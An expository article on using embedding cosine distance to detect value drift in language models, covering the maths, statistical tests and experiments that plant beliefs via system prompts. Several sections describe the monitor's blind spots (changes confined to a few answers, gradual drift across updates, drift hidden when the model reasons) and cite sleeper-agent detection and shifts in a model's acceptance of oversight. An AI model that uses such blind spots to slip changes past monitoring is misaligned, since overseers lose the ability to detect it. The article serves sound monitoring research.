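# Embedding distance between model outputs as a signal of value drift

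## Values, answers and sentence embeddings

Embedding distance measures how much two texts differ in content. An embedding model, which is separate from the chatbot under study, turns each text into a long list of numbers. A short calculation on the two lists then gives a single number, which is low for texts about the same thing and higher for texts about different things. Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this number to check whether a model still answers as it did before an update. Some AI safety researchers have used it for the harder task of detecting possible changes in a model's goals or values.

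Models often change without notice. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names and businesses retrain them for special tasks, and that either step can alter behaviour far from the task that prompted it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) records moral judgments that shifted while the model's identifier stayed the same. Deliberate training can also move a model's opinions a long way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on survey questions where most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and varied the share of examples that gave each party's answer. Of the copies' answers that matched either party's majority view, the share matching the Democrats ranged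 from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the mix.

### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a change in what a model favours, refuses or treats as important, either between versions or over the course of its use. Changes in wording, knowledge or skill also alter a model's text, but they are not value drift. For example, a new version that quotes this year's immigration figures instead of older ones has gained knowledge, and one that sets out its points in a clearer order has gained skill.

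A model can have values under this definition without holding them as a person does. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's subjective judgments across many contexts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the positions that underlie a model's responses to value-laden questions. A value-laden question, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", calls for a judgment, while a question about the current immigration rate calls only for a fact. Under both definitions, an observer cannot see a model's values directly and has to infer them from its answers.

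An observer can directly see a text's stance, which is its position for or against a claim or course of action. Bhatia and colleagues estimate a model's value on a topic by sampling five answers to each of 50 questions, having another model (GPT-4o) rate each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and averaging the results. By that measure, training a small Llama 3 model on logs of real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on synthetic instructions instead barely changed that probability but raised the probability of support by 0.15.

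Their immigration question also shows why values and wording are hard to separate. Suppose the old version of a model gives the baseline answer below, and the new version might give any of the other three. The answers are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No. The country should not stop immigration, because newcomers help the economy more than they strain public services. | – |
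| Reworded | I would advise against it. Migrants put in more than they take out, and closing the border would leave everyone poorer. | Wording |
| Reversed | Yes. The country should stop immigration, because newcomers strain public services more than they help the economy. | Stance |
| New reasons | No. The country should not stop immigration, because people who flee war have a right to seek safety. | Reasons |

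A good monitor of values would flag the reversed answer and ignore the reworded one. But the reversed answer keeps sixteen of the baseline's eighteen words and the reworded answer keeps four, so any measure that relies on vocabulary will rate the reversed answer as closer to the baseline.

The answer with new reasons takes the same stance as the baseline but justifies it by a duty to refugees instead of economic gain. A model that reasons this way could well disagree with its predecessor about whether to admit refugees who cost more than they contribute. That would be value drift, even though the model's stance on the original question hasn't changed. A single answer is weak evidence of such drift, though, because a model that gives weight to both reasons may mention only one of them in any given answer.

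### How sentence embeddings are made

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, built so that related texts get nearby vectors. The list has a fixed length, however long the text is. For example, the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used in several drift studies, produces 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, and the information lies in a vector's position relative to others.

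The current approach goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, a language-processing network from 2018, could rate the similarity of two sentences only by processing them together. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences therefore took nearly 50 million passes through the network, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once and averages the network's outputs for the individual words into one vector. Computing 10,000 vectors took about 5 seconds, and comparing them took about 0.01 seconds.

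Averaging alone gave poor vectors. On seven standard sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, plain BERT averages reached a mean correlation of 55 (100 would be perfect), worse than an older method that simply averages fixed word vectors. Further training raised this to 75. In that training two copies of the network with identical weights read one sentence each, and the training procedure adjusts the weights according to how the two vectors relate. Reimers and Gurevych tried three versions:

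- **Classification.** The network receives pairs from a collection of about a million, labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A small classifier must recover the label from the two vectors and the difference between them.
- **Regression.** People have scored each pair for similarity from 0 to 5, and training pushes the cosine similarity of the vectors towards that score.
- **Triplets.** The network receives an anchor sentence *a*, a related sentence *p* and an unrelated sentence *n*. Training reduces the quantity max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0), which reaches zero only when the related sentence lies closer to the anchor than the unrelated one by a margin of 1.

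Most newer embedding models are trained with a method related to the triplet method. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) describes how training raises the similarity between a query and a matching text while lowering the query's similarity to a batch of non-matching texts.

This training rewards shared topic because topic is usually enough to get the right answer. If the matching text is about immigration and the rest of the batch is about cooking, football and tax law, a network can do well without registering which side the text takes. In one of the Sentence-BERT experiments, the related sentence came from the same section of a Wikipedia article as the anchor and the unrelated one from a different section, so similarity meant closeness of theme. Trainers can add "hard negatives", such as texts on the right subject that take the wrong side,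 but somebody has to collect them. The contradiction labels in the classification version supply some information about opposition, but they only require the network to make contradictions recognisable to a classifier, not to place contradictory sentences any particular distance apart.

Training on arguments can make an embedding model measure similarity more strictly. Reimers and Gurevych used social-media arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, in which two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. A model trained on examples from all three topics reached a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 0.51. This drop matters for monitoring values because the questions cover many more than three topics.

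The documentation for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes an example of this result. On the page *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, the answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue" and passes the test. The page explains that the score mainly captures relevance, and that both sentences are about the sky and colours.

### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

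The usual way to compare two embeddings is by the angle between them. For vectors u and v, cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine distance is one minus that:

d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and their cosine distance is 0.04. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity or the distance, because both depend only on direction.

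Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles, and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Opposite vectors do not mean opposite opinions, because training does not place "yes" and "no" in opposite directions. Distances between text embeddings rarely exceed 1. *Similarity (embeddings)*, a documentation page for the language-model testing tool Promptfoo, gives typical cosine similarities (one minus the distance) as between 0 and 1. Many embedding models concentrate their vectors in an even narrower cone, a property known as anisotropy.

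### The monitoring procedure

Monitoring by embedding distance takes six steps.

1. Choose a fixed set of questions. For values these should be value-laden; Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 of them, spread over 11 topics such as immigration and abortion.
2. Put the questions to the baseline version, meaning the earlier version that will serve as the standard, and store its answers. Several answers per question are better than one.
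3. After an update, or at regular intervals, put the same questions to the current version with the same settings.
4. Embed the old and new answers with the same embedding model. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.
5. Compute the distances. One option is to compare old and new answers question by question and average the results. The other is to average all the baseline embeddings into a centroid, c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N, and measure how far new answers lie from it.
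6. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The centroid version is simpler to store, but it doesn't show which question produced the change. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses it to look for models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The method averages the embeddings of known safe responses, measures each new response's cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from that centroid, and expresses the result in standard deviations from the typical score of safe responses. Arize's *embedding drift* documentation describes a commercial monitoring product that also compares centroids, but by straight-line distance instead of angle.

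A threshold is difficult to set because the distance between two sets of answers is above zero even when the model has not changed. Models usually pick their words partly at random. Zhang and colleagues asked two leading models five times to choose a fitting emoji for a text, at a setting meant to keep randomness low, and more than half of the queries drew inconsistent answers. Consistency also varies between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Claude models gave the same verdict on 97.5 to 98.8 percent of identical prompts sent again two to four weeks later, while a GPT model did so on 85.6 percent only days later. A fixed threshold would treat these models very differently. It is sounder to measure the null distance, which is the distance between two sets of answers sampled from the same unchanged model, and to test whether the new distance clearly exceeds it, for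 instance with a permutation test that shuffles old and new answers together.

Developers often use rougher methods in practice. In Promptfoo, a developer specifies an expected output and a minimum similarity, which is 0.8 in the documentation's example. The tool embeds the expected output and the model's output, by default with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the test passes if their cosine similarity is at least the minimum. If the expected output is a stored baseline answer, this is the question-by-question procedure with a cut-off at distance 0.2. The documentation describes the test as a general check on outputs and makes no claim about values.

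Alignment research also uses this calculation. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) monitor a model as it repeatedly revises its own work. They measure what they call semantic drift as half the cosine distance between its first response and its current one. They combine this with changes in vocabulary, format and the overall spread of responses into a "Goal Drift Index", giving semantic drift the largest weight (0.38), and stop the process if the index passes 0.44. They tested it on programming, school mathematics and factual questions, which could not show whether the index would respond to a change in values.

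### Why the method attracts users

The method's main attraction is its low cost. Arize's *embedding distance* page explains that a comparison takes two requests to an embedding service, or one if the baseline embedding is already stored. A judge model has to assess every answer, and Bhatia and colleagues said they stopped at 550 questions because of that expense. The method also works on any model that answers questions through an API, the interface outside programs use to send it requests. Kaplan notes that techniques that read a model's internal activations are sensitive, but outside evaluators of closed models cannot use them.

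Computing embedding distance also requires no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance what a good answer is or which stance each answer takes. Acting on the distance is harder to do without them. Sahoo and colleagues set their weights and threshold using responses that people had marked as drifted or not, and the sleeper-agent study tuned its threshold for detection accuracy, which also requires known cases. A null distance needs no labels, but exceeding it shows only that the answers changed in some way.

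Bhatia and colleagues used sentence embeddings to find training examples on the same topic as their questions, and GPT-4o to decide what stance each example took. Evidently AI's *LLM regression testing*, a tutorial on comparing old and new answers, lists embedding similarity as one option, then turns to judge models for correctness and style, explaining that users often need more specific criteria.

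### From values to a distance

Reading value drift off an embedding distance relies on a chain of inference:

values → answers → embeddings → distance

A monitor based on embedding distance can detect value drift only if the change in values alters the model's answers, the altered answers get different embeddings, and the difference still shows when the embeddings are reduced to a single number. Even then, a large distance shows that values have changed only if nothing else could have produced it.

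A model's values can change without its answers changing. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. Readings of the model's internal activations shifted steadily as that share grew. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on only correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers shifted as well. A monitor given only the answers produced with reasoning on would have had almost nothing to detect, however good its embeddings.

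Tests on texts whose stance is already known examine the link from answers to embeddings. They show whether the reversed immigration answer would land further from the baseline than the reworded one, and comparisons of embedding models show how much that depends on the model. The link from embeddings to distance is partly a matter of mathematics, since a single number cannot record the direction in which a vector moved. Studies that score texts along a value direction, a line in embedding space from one moral pole to the other, try to recover that information. Tests that vary only length, tone or formatting check the inference from distance back to values by measuring how much distance arises when values stay the same.

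Experimenters can test the whole chain in two ways. They can introduce a known change in a model and check whether the distance changes. For changes they did not introduce, they can compare the distance with an independent measure of behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or which side it takes on survey questions.

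## What the mathematics of cosine distance allows

Cosine distance combines every difference between two texts into one number, and the features that take up most of the vector have the most influence on it. Suppose, as an idealised example, that an embedding has length 1 and consists of three parts, which record a text's topic, stance and style. Each part has its own coordinates, so a change in one doesn't affect the others. The squared lengths of the parts add up to 1, so they act as weights. Let the weights be 0.90 for topic, 0.04 for stance and 0.06 for style. These values are invented for illustration.

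The cosine similarity of two such embeddings is a weighted sum:

cos(u, v) = 0.90 T + 0.04 S + 0.06 Y

T, S and Y are the cosine similarities of the topic, stance and style parts taken separately. Each is 1 if the two parts match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Change from the baseline answer | Calculation | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance reversed | 0.90 − 0.04 + 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
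| Style reversed | 0.90 + 0.04 − 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both reversed | 0.90 − 0.04 − 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated topic | 0 + 0.04 + 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With these weights, an answer that disagrees with the baseline but keeps its style is closer to it than an answer that agrees but has the opposite style. Reversing a part adds twice its weight to the distance, so a change of stance can add at most 0.08. Even an answer that reverses both stance and style would still pass a Promptfoo test with a minimum similarity of 0.8.

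The vector still fully records the stance, so a program that looked only at the stance coordinates would sort these answers without error, but cosine distance gives those coordinates very little weight. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a similar mismatch in real networks. They compared several representations of each sentence, including the average of its word vectors and the vector of a special summary token. In the network Electra, these two vectors were almost at right angles, yet simple classifiers trained on either one did about equally well on tests of word forms, grammar and meaning. In another network, RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but classifiers trained on them performed very differently on some tasks. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of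 coordinates, which cosine similarity does not reflect. Their evidence bears only indirectly on monitoring, because they compared different representations of the same sentence and used networks without the extra training that embedding models receive.

Anisotropy also changes the scale of the distances. If a fixed component shared by all texts made up half of every vector's squared length, every distance in the table would halve. The order of the answers would stay the same, but a threshold chosen for one embedding model would be wrong for another. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recommends reporting the similarity of randomly paired texts alongside any trend, which helps readers judge the trend's size.

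### Averaging over many answers

Monitors usually pool the answers to hundreds of questions. Suppose a new version of the model reverses its stance on 10 percent of them and repeats the baseline answers exactly on the rest. Comparing old and new answers question by question gives a distance of 0.08 for each reversed answer and 0 for the others, so the mean distance is 0.008.

The distance between centroids is about ten times smaller. For simplicity, let all the baseline answers share one topic, stance and style. The stance coordinate of each is √0.04 = 0.2. After the update it is 0.2 in nine answers out of ten and −0.2 in the tenth, which averages 0.16. The topic and style coordinates do not move. The two centroids are therefore

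- old: (0.949, 0.200, 0.245)
- new: (0.949, 0.160, 0.245)

and the cosine distance between them is about 0.0008.

If a share p of the answers reverses stance and stance has weight w, the mean per-question distance is 2wp, which grows in proportion to p. For small p, the centroid distance is approximately 2w(1 − w)p², which grows with the square of p.

| Share of answers reversed | Mean per-question distance | Distance between centroids |
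|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Comparing centroids can therefore miss even a drastic change if it affects few answers. If a model began to help with one dangerous type of request but answered everything else as before, its centroid would barely move.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel in the centroid. Kulkarni (2026) points out in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, an introduction to the field, that two tight clusters of vectors pointing in opposite directions can have an average of length close to zero. If a model switched from support to opposition on 5 percent of questions and from opposition to support on another 5 percent, the stance coordinate of the centroid would not move, but the mean per-question distance would still be 0.008.

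Linguists face the same choice when they measure how a word's meaning has changed between older and newer texts. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) says the centroid method measures the shift in a word's dominant meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, argue that this method can miss a new meaning that appears in only a few uses, and that averaging over all pairs of old and new uses has a similar weakness. They instead matched each use with its nearest counterpart from the other period, which raised the correlation with human ratings of change from about 0.35 to about 0.40 for general-purpose multilingual models. A monitor has an easier task because its old and new answers are already paired by question.

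Even a mean of per-question distances dilutes a change concentrated in a few questions. In a preliminary run, Kaplan used a judge model to score a model's answers on seven dimensions of alignment before and after harmful training. The overall score did not move, although two dimensions, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly. Averaging has the same effect on embedding distances. Listing the distances by topic, along with the largest individual distances, keeps information that the overall mean discards.

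### The null distance

So far the example has assumed that an unchanged model repeats itself exactly. Real models vary their answers, and the size of the resulting null distance follows from a short calculation. Let u and v be the embeddings of two answers to the same question, sampled independently from one unchanged model and scaled to length 1. Let m be the average embedding over all the answers the model might give. For vectors of length 1 the cosine is simply the dot product, and for independent samples the expected dot product is the dot product of the averages:

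E[cos(u, v)] = m · m = ‖m‖²

expected null distance = 1 − ‖m‖²

The length of m is 1 if all the answers have the same embedding and less than 1 otherwise. The expected null distance is therefore above zero for any model whose answers differ in their embeddings.

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding identity for finite samples. The mean cosine similarity over all pairs with one member from each set equals the dot product of the two sets' average unit vectors. A monitor can therefore store one average vector per question instead of every answer. When both sets are the same, the result needs a correction because each answer is also paired with itself. With five answers per question, these self-pairs lower the null distance by 20 percent.

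In the example, suppose the unchanged model picks one of two opposite styles at random each time. Half of all pairs match in style and have distance 0, and the other half have distance 0.12, so the null distance is 0.06. If an update reverses the stance on 10 percent of questions, the mean per-question distance rises to 0.068, of which 0.06 is chance variation and only 0.008 comes from the change in stance.

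Subtracting the baseline's null distance is enough if the new version's answers are exactly as varied as the old ones. If they are not, the monitor needs the null distance of both versions:

excess = d(old, new) − ½ [d(old, old) + d(new, new)] = ½ ‖m_old − m_new‖²

Here d is the expected distance between two answers to the same question. The excess is zero whenever the average embedding has not changed.

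This correction can hide a change that appears in only a small share of the answers to each question. Suppose the new version reverses its stance on every question, but only in one answer out of ten. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses the term "gradual drift" for this type of transition, in which old and new behaviour mix. The distance between versions is again 0.068, but the excess is only 0.0008, as small as the centroid distance. The correction treats the rest as greater variety in the new version's answers, because an average distance cannot distinguish occasional reversals from more varied phrasing. Per-question comparison keeps its advantage only if the reversals are concentrated on particular questions.

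An estimate of the excess also carries random error. To account for this, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample many answers before and after a change. They compute the cosine similarities within the first set and between the two sets, measure how far the two collections of similarities differ, and compare the result with what random reshuffling produces. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are not independent. In one test they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act as a doctor, a nurse or a similar professional. The differences ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was statistically significant. An instruction to act as a comedian gave GPT-4 a statistically significant difference of 0.32. Without the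 reshuffling, a difference of 0.25 might have looked like a substantial change.

Detecting rare changes takes very large samples. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which a test at the usual 5 percent significance level will find 80 percent of the time. In the example with random style, with one old and one new answer per question and a null distance known exactly, detecting reversals on 10 percent of questions takes about 500 questions, and detecting them on 1 percent takes about 45,000.

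Testing each question separately avoids the dilution but requires more answers per question. With 550 questions, as Bhatia and colleagues used, the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00009. Five old and five new answers can be divided into two groups in only 252 ways, so a permutation test on them cannot give a p-value below about 0.004. With nine of each, the p-value can fall below the corrected threshold.

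### A distance has no sign

Kaplan also ran a null test, sampling every model twice and comparing the two samples. Across 40 models and settings, the share of answers scored as aligned on self-interest differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. That average is close to zero because positive and negative differences largely cancel. Cosine distances cannot be negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

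Cosine distance also has no sign to show which way a model changed. The distance from u to v equals the distance from v to u, so swapping the old and new versions gives the same result. If the old version wrote phishing emails on request and the new one refuses, the distance is the same as if the two were reversed. A monitor that raises an alarm at a given distance will therefore respond the same way whether the model became safer or less safe.

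In experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, their Goal Drift Index averaged 0.32 on programming tasks while the quality score rose from 0.67 to 0.80. On questions that test truthfulness, the index averaged 0.35 and quality rose from 0.68 to 0.70. The index alone would not have shown that the responses improved in both cases.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simpler unsigned statistic, the probability that two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the update may have improved the outcomes, but the requests whose outcomes changed need inspection. Embedding distance can also help select requests for inspection if the monitor ranks questions by distance and a person or a judge model reads the answers at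 the top. In the example, however, many of those answers would differ only in style.

Unlike cosine distance, the difference between the two vectors, v − u, changes sign when the versions are swapped, and scoring along a value direction uses this property.

### Slow movement over many updates

A monitor can compare each version either with the one before it or with a fixed baseline version. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose each of ten updates turns a model's average embedding by 5 degrees, always in the same direction. Each consecutive comparison gives a distance of

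1 − cos 5° ≈ 0.004

which any reasonable threshold would let through. After ten updates the embedding has turned by 50 degrees, and its distance from the original is

1 − cos 50° ≈ 0.36

Adding up the ten small distances does not solve the problem, because their sum is only about 0.04. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a tenth of the turn produces about a hundredth of the distance. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, shows that cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between vectors of length 1, and that it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. This rule does hold for angles. Ten turns of 5 degrees can move a vector at most 50 degrees from its starting direction, so the sum of the angles is an upper limit on the total movement.

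Ten steps in different directions produce a smaller final distance than ten steps in the same direction. If each step is at right angles to all the previous movement, the final distance is about 0.04. If five steps go out and five come back, it is 0. The ten consecutive distances are the same in all these cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

Successive updates to real models can move in opposite directions and partly cancel out. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how severely different models grade essays. The severity score rose by 45 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 133 between 4.5 and 4.6. The net change is a fall of 88 points, but the total movement, ignoring direction, is 178. These scores measure grading habits rather than values.

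Slow changes of stance are even harder to detect. In the worked example, a complete reversal turns the whole embedding by only 23 degrees, because most of the embedding reflects topic and style, which don't change. If the stance part turned by 18 degrees at each of ten updates, moving from support to opposition through more and more qualified positions, each consecutive distance would be about 0.002. The example's null distance, 0.06, is thirty times larger. Only a comparison of the final version with the original would show the full distance of 0.08.

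Hinder and colleagues describe the same options in general research on drift detection, where reference samples can stay fixed, slide forward in time or grow as new data arrive. A sliding reference has the same weakness as comparing consecutive versions, because the present is compared with the recent past. A growing reference has a milder form of this weakness, because slow drift gradually becomes part of the standard if a monitor adds each approved version's answers to its centroid. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online-shopping data, used a sliding reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another, and notes that the fixed one also reduces computation.

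Distance from a fixed baseline also includes harmless changes that accumulate over time. After several updates, new facts and new habits of phrasing may have moved the answers further than any change in values. Comparing consecutive versions still helps find the update at which a sudden change occurred. When the distance from the fixed baseline rises without such a jump, someone has to read the old and new answers side by side to find out what changed.

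## Experiments that plant a change in a model

Researchers can test a drift monitor directly by changing a model on purpose and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. They then know exactly what changed, which outsiders rarely know about an ordinary update. Most of these experiments change the system prompt, a standing instruction that an operator places before the user's messages. This requires no training and takes effect at once. A few experiments retrain the model instead.

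### The permutation test

An experiment that plants a change in a model has to separate the effect of that change from the null distance, which is the distance between outputs when the model hasn't changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent GPT-4o mini identical prompts 20 to 30 times. Distinct answers made up 24 percent of the total even at the lowest randomness setting, and 99 percent at a higher one.

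Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) devised a permutation test called Prompt Detective to find out whether a service is using someone else's system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to look for ideological steering. The test has six steps.

1. Put the same questions to both versions of the model, several times each, and embed all the answers.
2. Average each version's embeddings, over all questions, into a centroid. Compute the cosine similarity of the two centroids.
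3. For each question, pool the old and new answers, shuffle them and deal them into two groups of equal size.
4. Compute the centroids and their similarity again for the shuffled groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one, or lower.
6. Conclude that the versions differ if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

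If the two versions behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and the real similarity should be typical of the shuffled ones. Suppose each version answers one question three times. The old version always supports a policy, the new one always opposes it, and the answers differ in no other way. There are 20 ways to label three of the six answers "old" and three "new". Only the true labeling and its reverse separate the stances completely, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, which is not significant. If the same reversal occurs on a second question, there are 20 × 20 = 400 labelings, and the p-value falls to 2/400 = 0.005.

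Pooling the questions therefore gives far more power than testing each one alone, but it has the same weakness as comparing centroids. If the second reversal went from opposition to support, the two changes would cancel in the idealised embedding of the previous section, and the p-value would be 1.

The variant by Rauba and colleagues avoids centroids. For each question, it compares the similarities between answers from the same version with the similarities between answers from different versions. It measures the difference between these two collections with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if their distributions are the same, so it responds to the shape of a distribution as well as its average. This helps when a change appears in only one answer out of ten. Such a change barely moves the average, but it lowers a tenth of the similarities between versions, which a comparison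 of whole distributions can detect if the samples are large enough.

### What a rejection means

A significant result shows that the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, but not how they differ. A corrected fact, a new habit of using bullet points and a new view on abortion can all give the same p-value. A test can even detect a difference without any information about content. *You've Changed* (2025) compares only the distributions of linguistic features in two sets of texts, and reports that this is enough to tell language models apart and to detect subtle tampering with a prompt.

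Rauba and colleagues interpret a rejection as a "detectable shift in meaning". This interpretation relies on their explicit assumption that embeddings are "semantic-preserving", which requires pairs of outputs that people find equally similar to have equal distances, up to a rescaling that keeps the order. Embeddings can violate this requirement, as the high score for the blue and yellow skies in the LlamaIndex example suggests. Even when the assumption holds, a shift in meaning need not be a shift in values, because new knowledge also changes what an answer means.

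Their own experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of embedding model and statistic. In the healthcare test described earlier, they expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged. None of the four produced a significant difference with OpenAI's ada-002 as the embedding model, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. In one comparison of eight roles, four medical and four others such as a comedian and a child, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was significant for two roles, while the energy distance, another standard measure, was significant for all eight.

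### Planted beliefs

Kröger and Barkett ran the closest test of the method on values. They collected answers under a neutral system prompt and under one with a planted belief, then compared the two sets of answers with Prompt Detective. Each experiment used five open questions that GPT-4o wrote to bring out a person's outlook without asking for it directly.

The first experiment changed a neutral prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant," by adding a religious worldview. It used 20 worldviews, from Catholic to atheist, and 20 ways of phrasing the addition. The questions were about religion, for example whether religious traditions should influence national laws.

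The second experiment planted sympathy for one of 20 political controversies and conspiracy theories, such as Pizzagate and the flat Earth. The prompts told the model to let the belief influence its answers without stating it. The questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality and surveillance, and never mentioned the theory.

The third used the long system prompt that the company xAI published for its model Grok 4. Kröger and Barkett added an instruction to favour traditional values and rewrote four existing ones to fit a conservative Christian worldview.

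As controls, they also compared answers collected under two identical prompts. The significance level was 0.05 throughout.

| Planted change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
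| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
| Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

In total, the test detected 444 of 454 planted changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls. The false alarm rate of 2.6 percent is good evidence that the shuffling accounts for chance variation. All 37 Grok detections concern the same rewritten prompt, so that result covers only one change.

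The experiments cannot show that the test responded to the beliefs. Every control used identical prompts, so no control changed the style of the answers without changing their values. The changed prompts always added text, and most of them gave the model a new role to play. Some of the conspiracy prompts also specified a different style, such as one that included "refined, subtle tones" and another that instructed the model to respond delicately. A test that measured only tone might have detected these prompts too.

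An example in the paper's appendix shows how style and stance can change together. Under the neutral prompt, a question about abortion policy produced a bulleted list of points on which people agree and disagree. Under a prompt with conservative Christian values, it produced three first-person paragraphs in favor of protecting unborn children. The responses differ in stance, format and voice, and a single embedding distance combines all three differences.

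Vocabulary could also explain the result of the religious experiment. The prompts did not tell the model to hide its faith, and a model that has just been told it follows the Quran is likely to mention the Quran when asked about faith and morality. Embeddings easily pick up such a change in subject matter. The conspiracy experiment is a better test in this respect because a question about schools gives the model no reason to mention the flat Earth.

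Kröger and Barkett say the main problem is that the method is highly sensitive and may flag differences that do not matter. They cite Levin and colleagues, who found that even typos in a system prompt produce detectable shifts, although typos are unlikely to affect a model's stance on important issues. They suggest comparing a model's answers with the positions of political parties to isolate ideology, but consider existing evaluations of this kind too resource-intensive to run often. They also note that they changed only system prompts, while a provider could steer a model through training or the documents it retrieves.

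### Changes that should not count

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) supplied the kind of control that was missing, a change that nobody would call a change of values. They asked a small Llama 3 model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again about "R.A. Fisher". Adding the two full stops raised the share of "yes" answers from 87 to 95 percent. With enough samples, that difference will be statistically significant on any standard test.

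Acharyya and colleagues found the same problem with open-ended answers and embeddings. They asked a small Gemma model to explain why Fisher was a great statistician, with and without the full stops, and ran a permutation-type test on the embedded answers. The test rejected equality far more often than they wanted. They call such results statistically significant but not operationally significant, meaning that the difference is real but the user has no reason to care about it.

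Their remedy is to change the null hypothesis. They collect answers to many harmless rewordings and test whether the new answers fall outside that whole range, rather than whether they match the answers to one exact wording. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest harmless variant, and the test rejects only if that distance exceeds a margin. On yes-or-no answers, the test stopped rejecting the version with full stops but still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". The smallest sample that gave a valid test was two million answers. Acharyya and colleagues leave open answers, which a value monitor would need to handle, for future work.

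A monitor could use a simpler form of this idea. Before an update, it could collect baseline answers under several harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a formal tone and another asking for short paragraphs. The distances among these sets would show how far answers move when values stay the same. A distance measured after the update would deserve more attention if it exceeded all of these than if it exceeded only the null distance.

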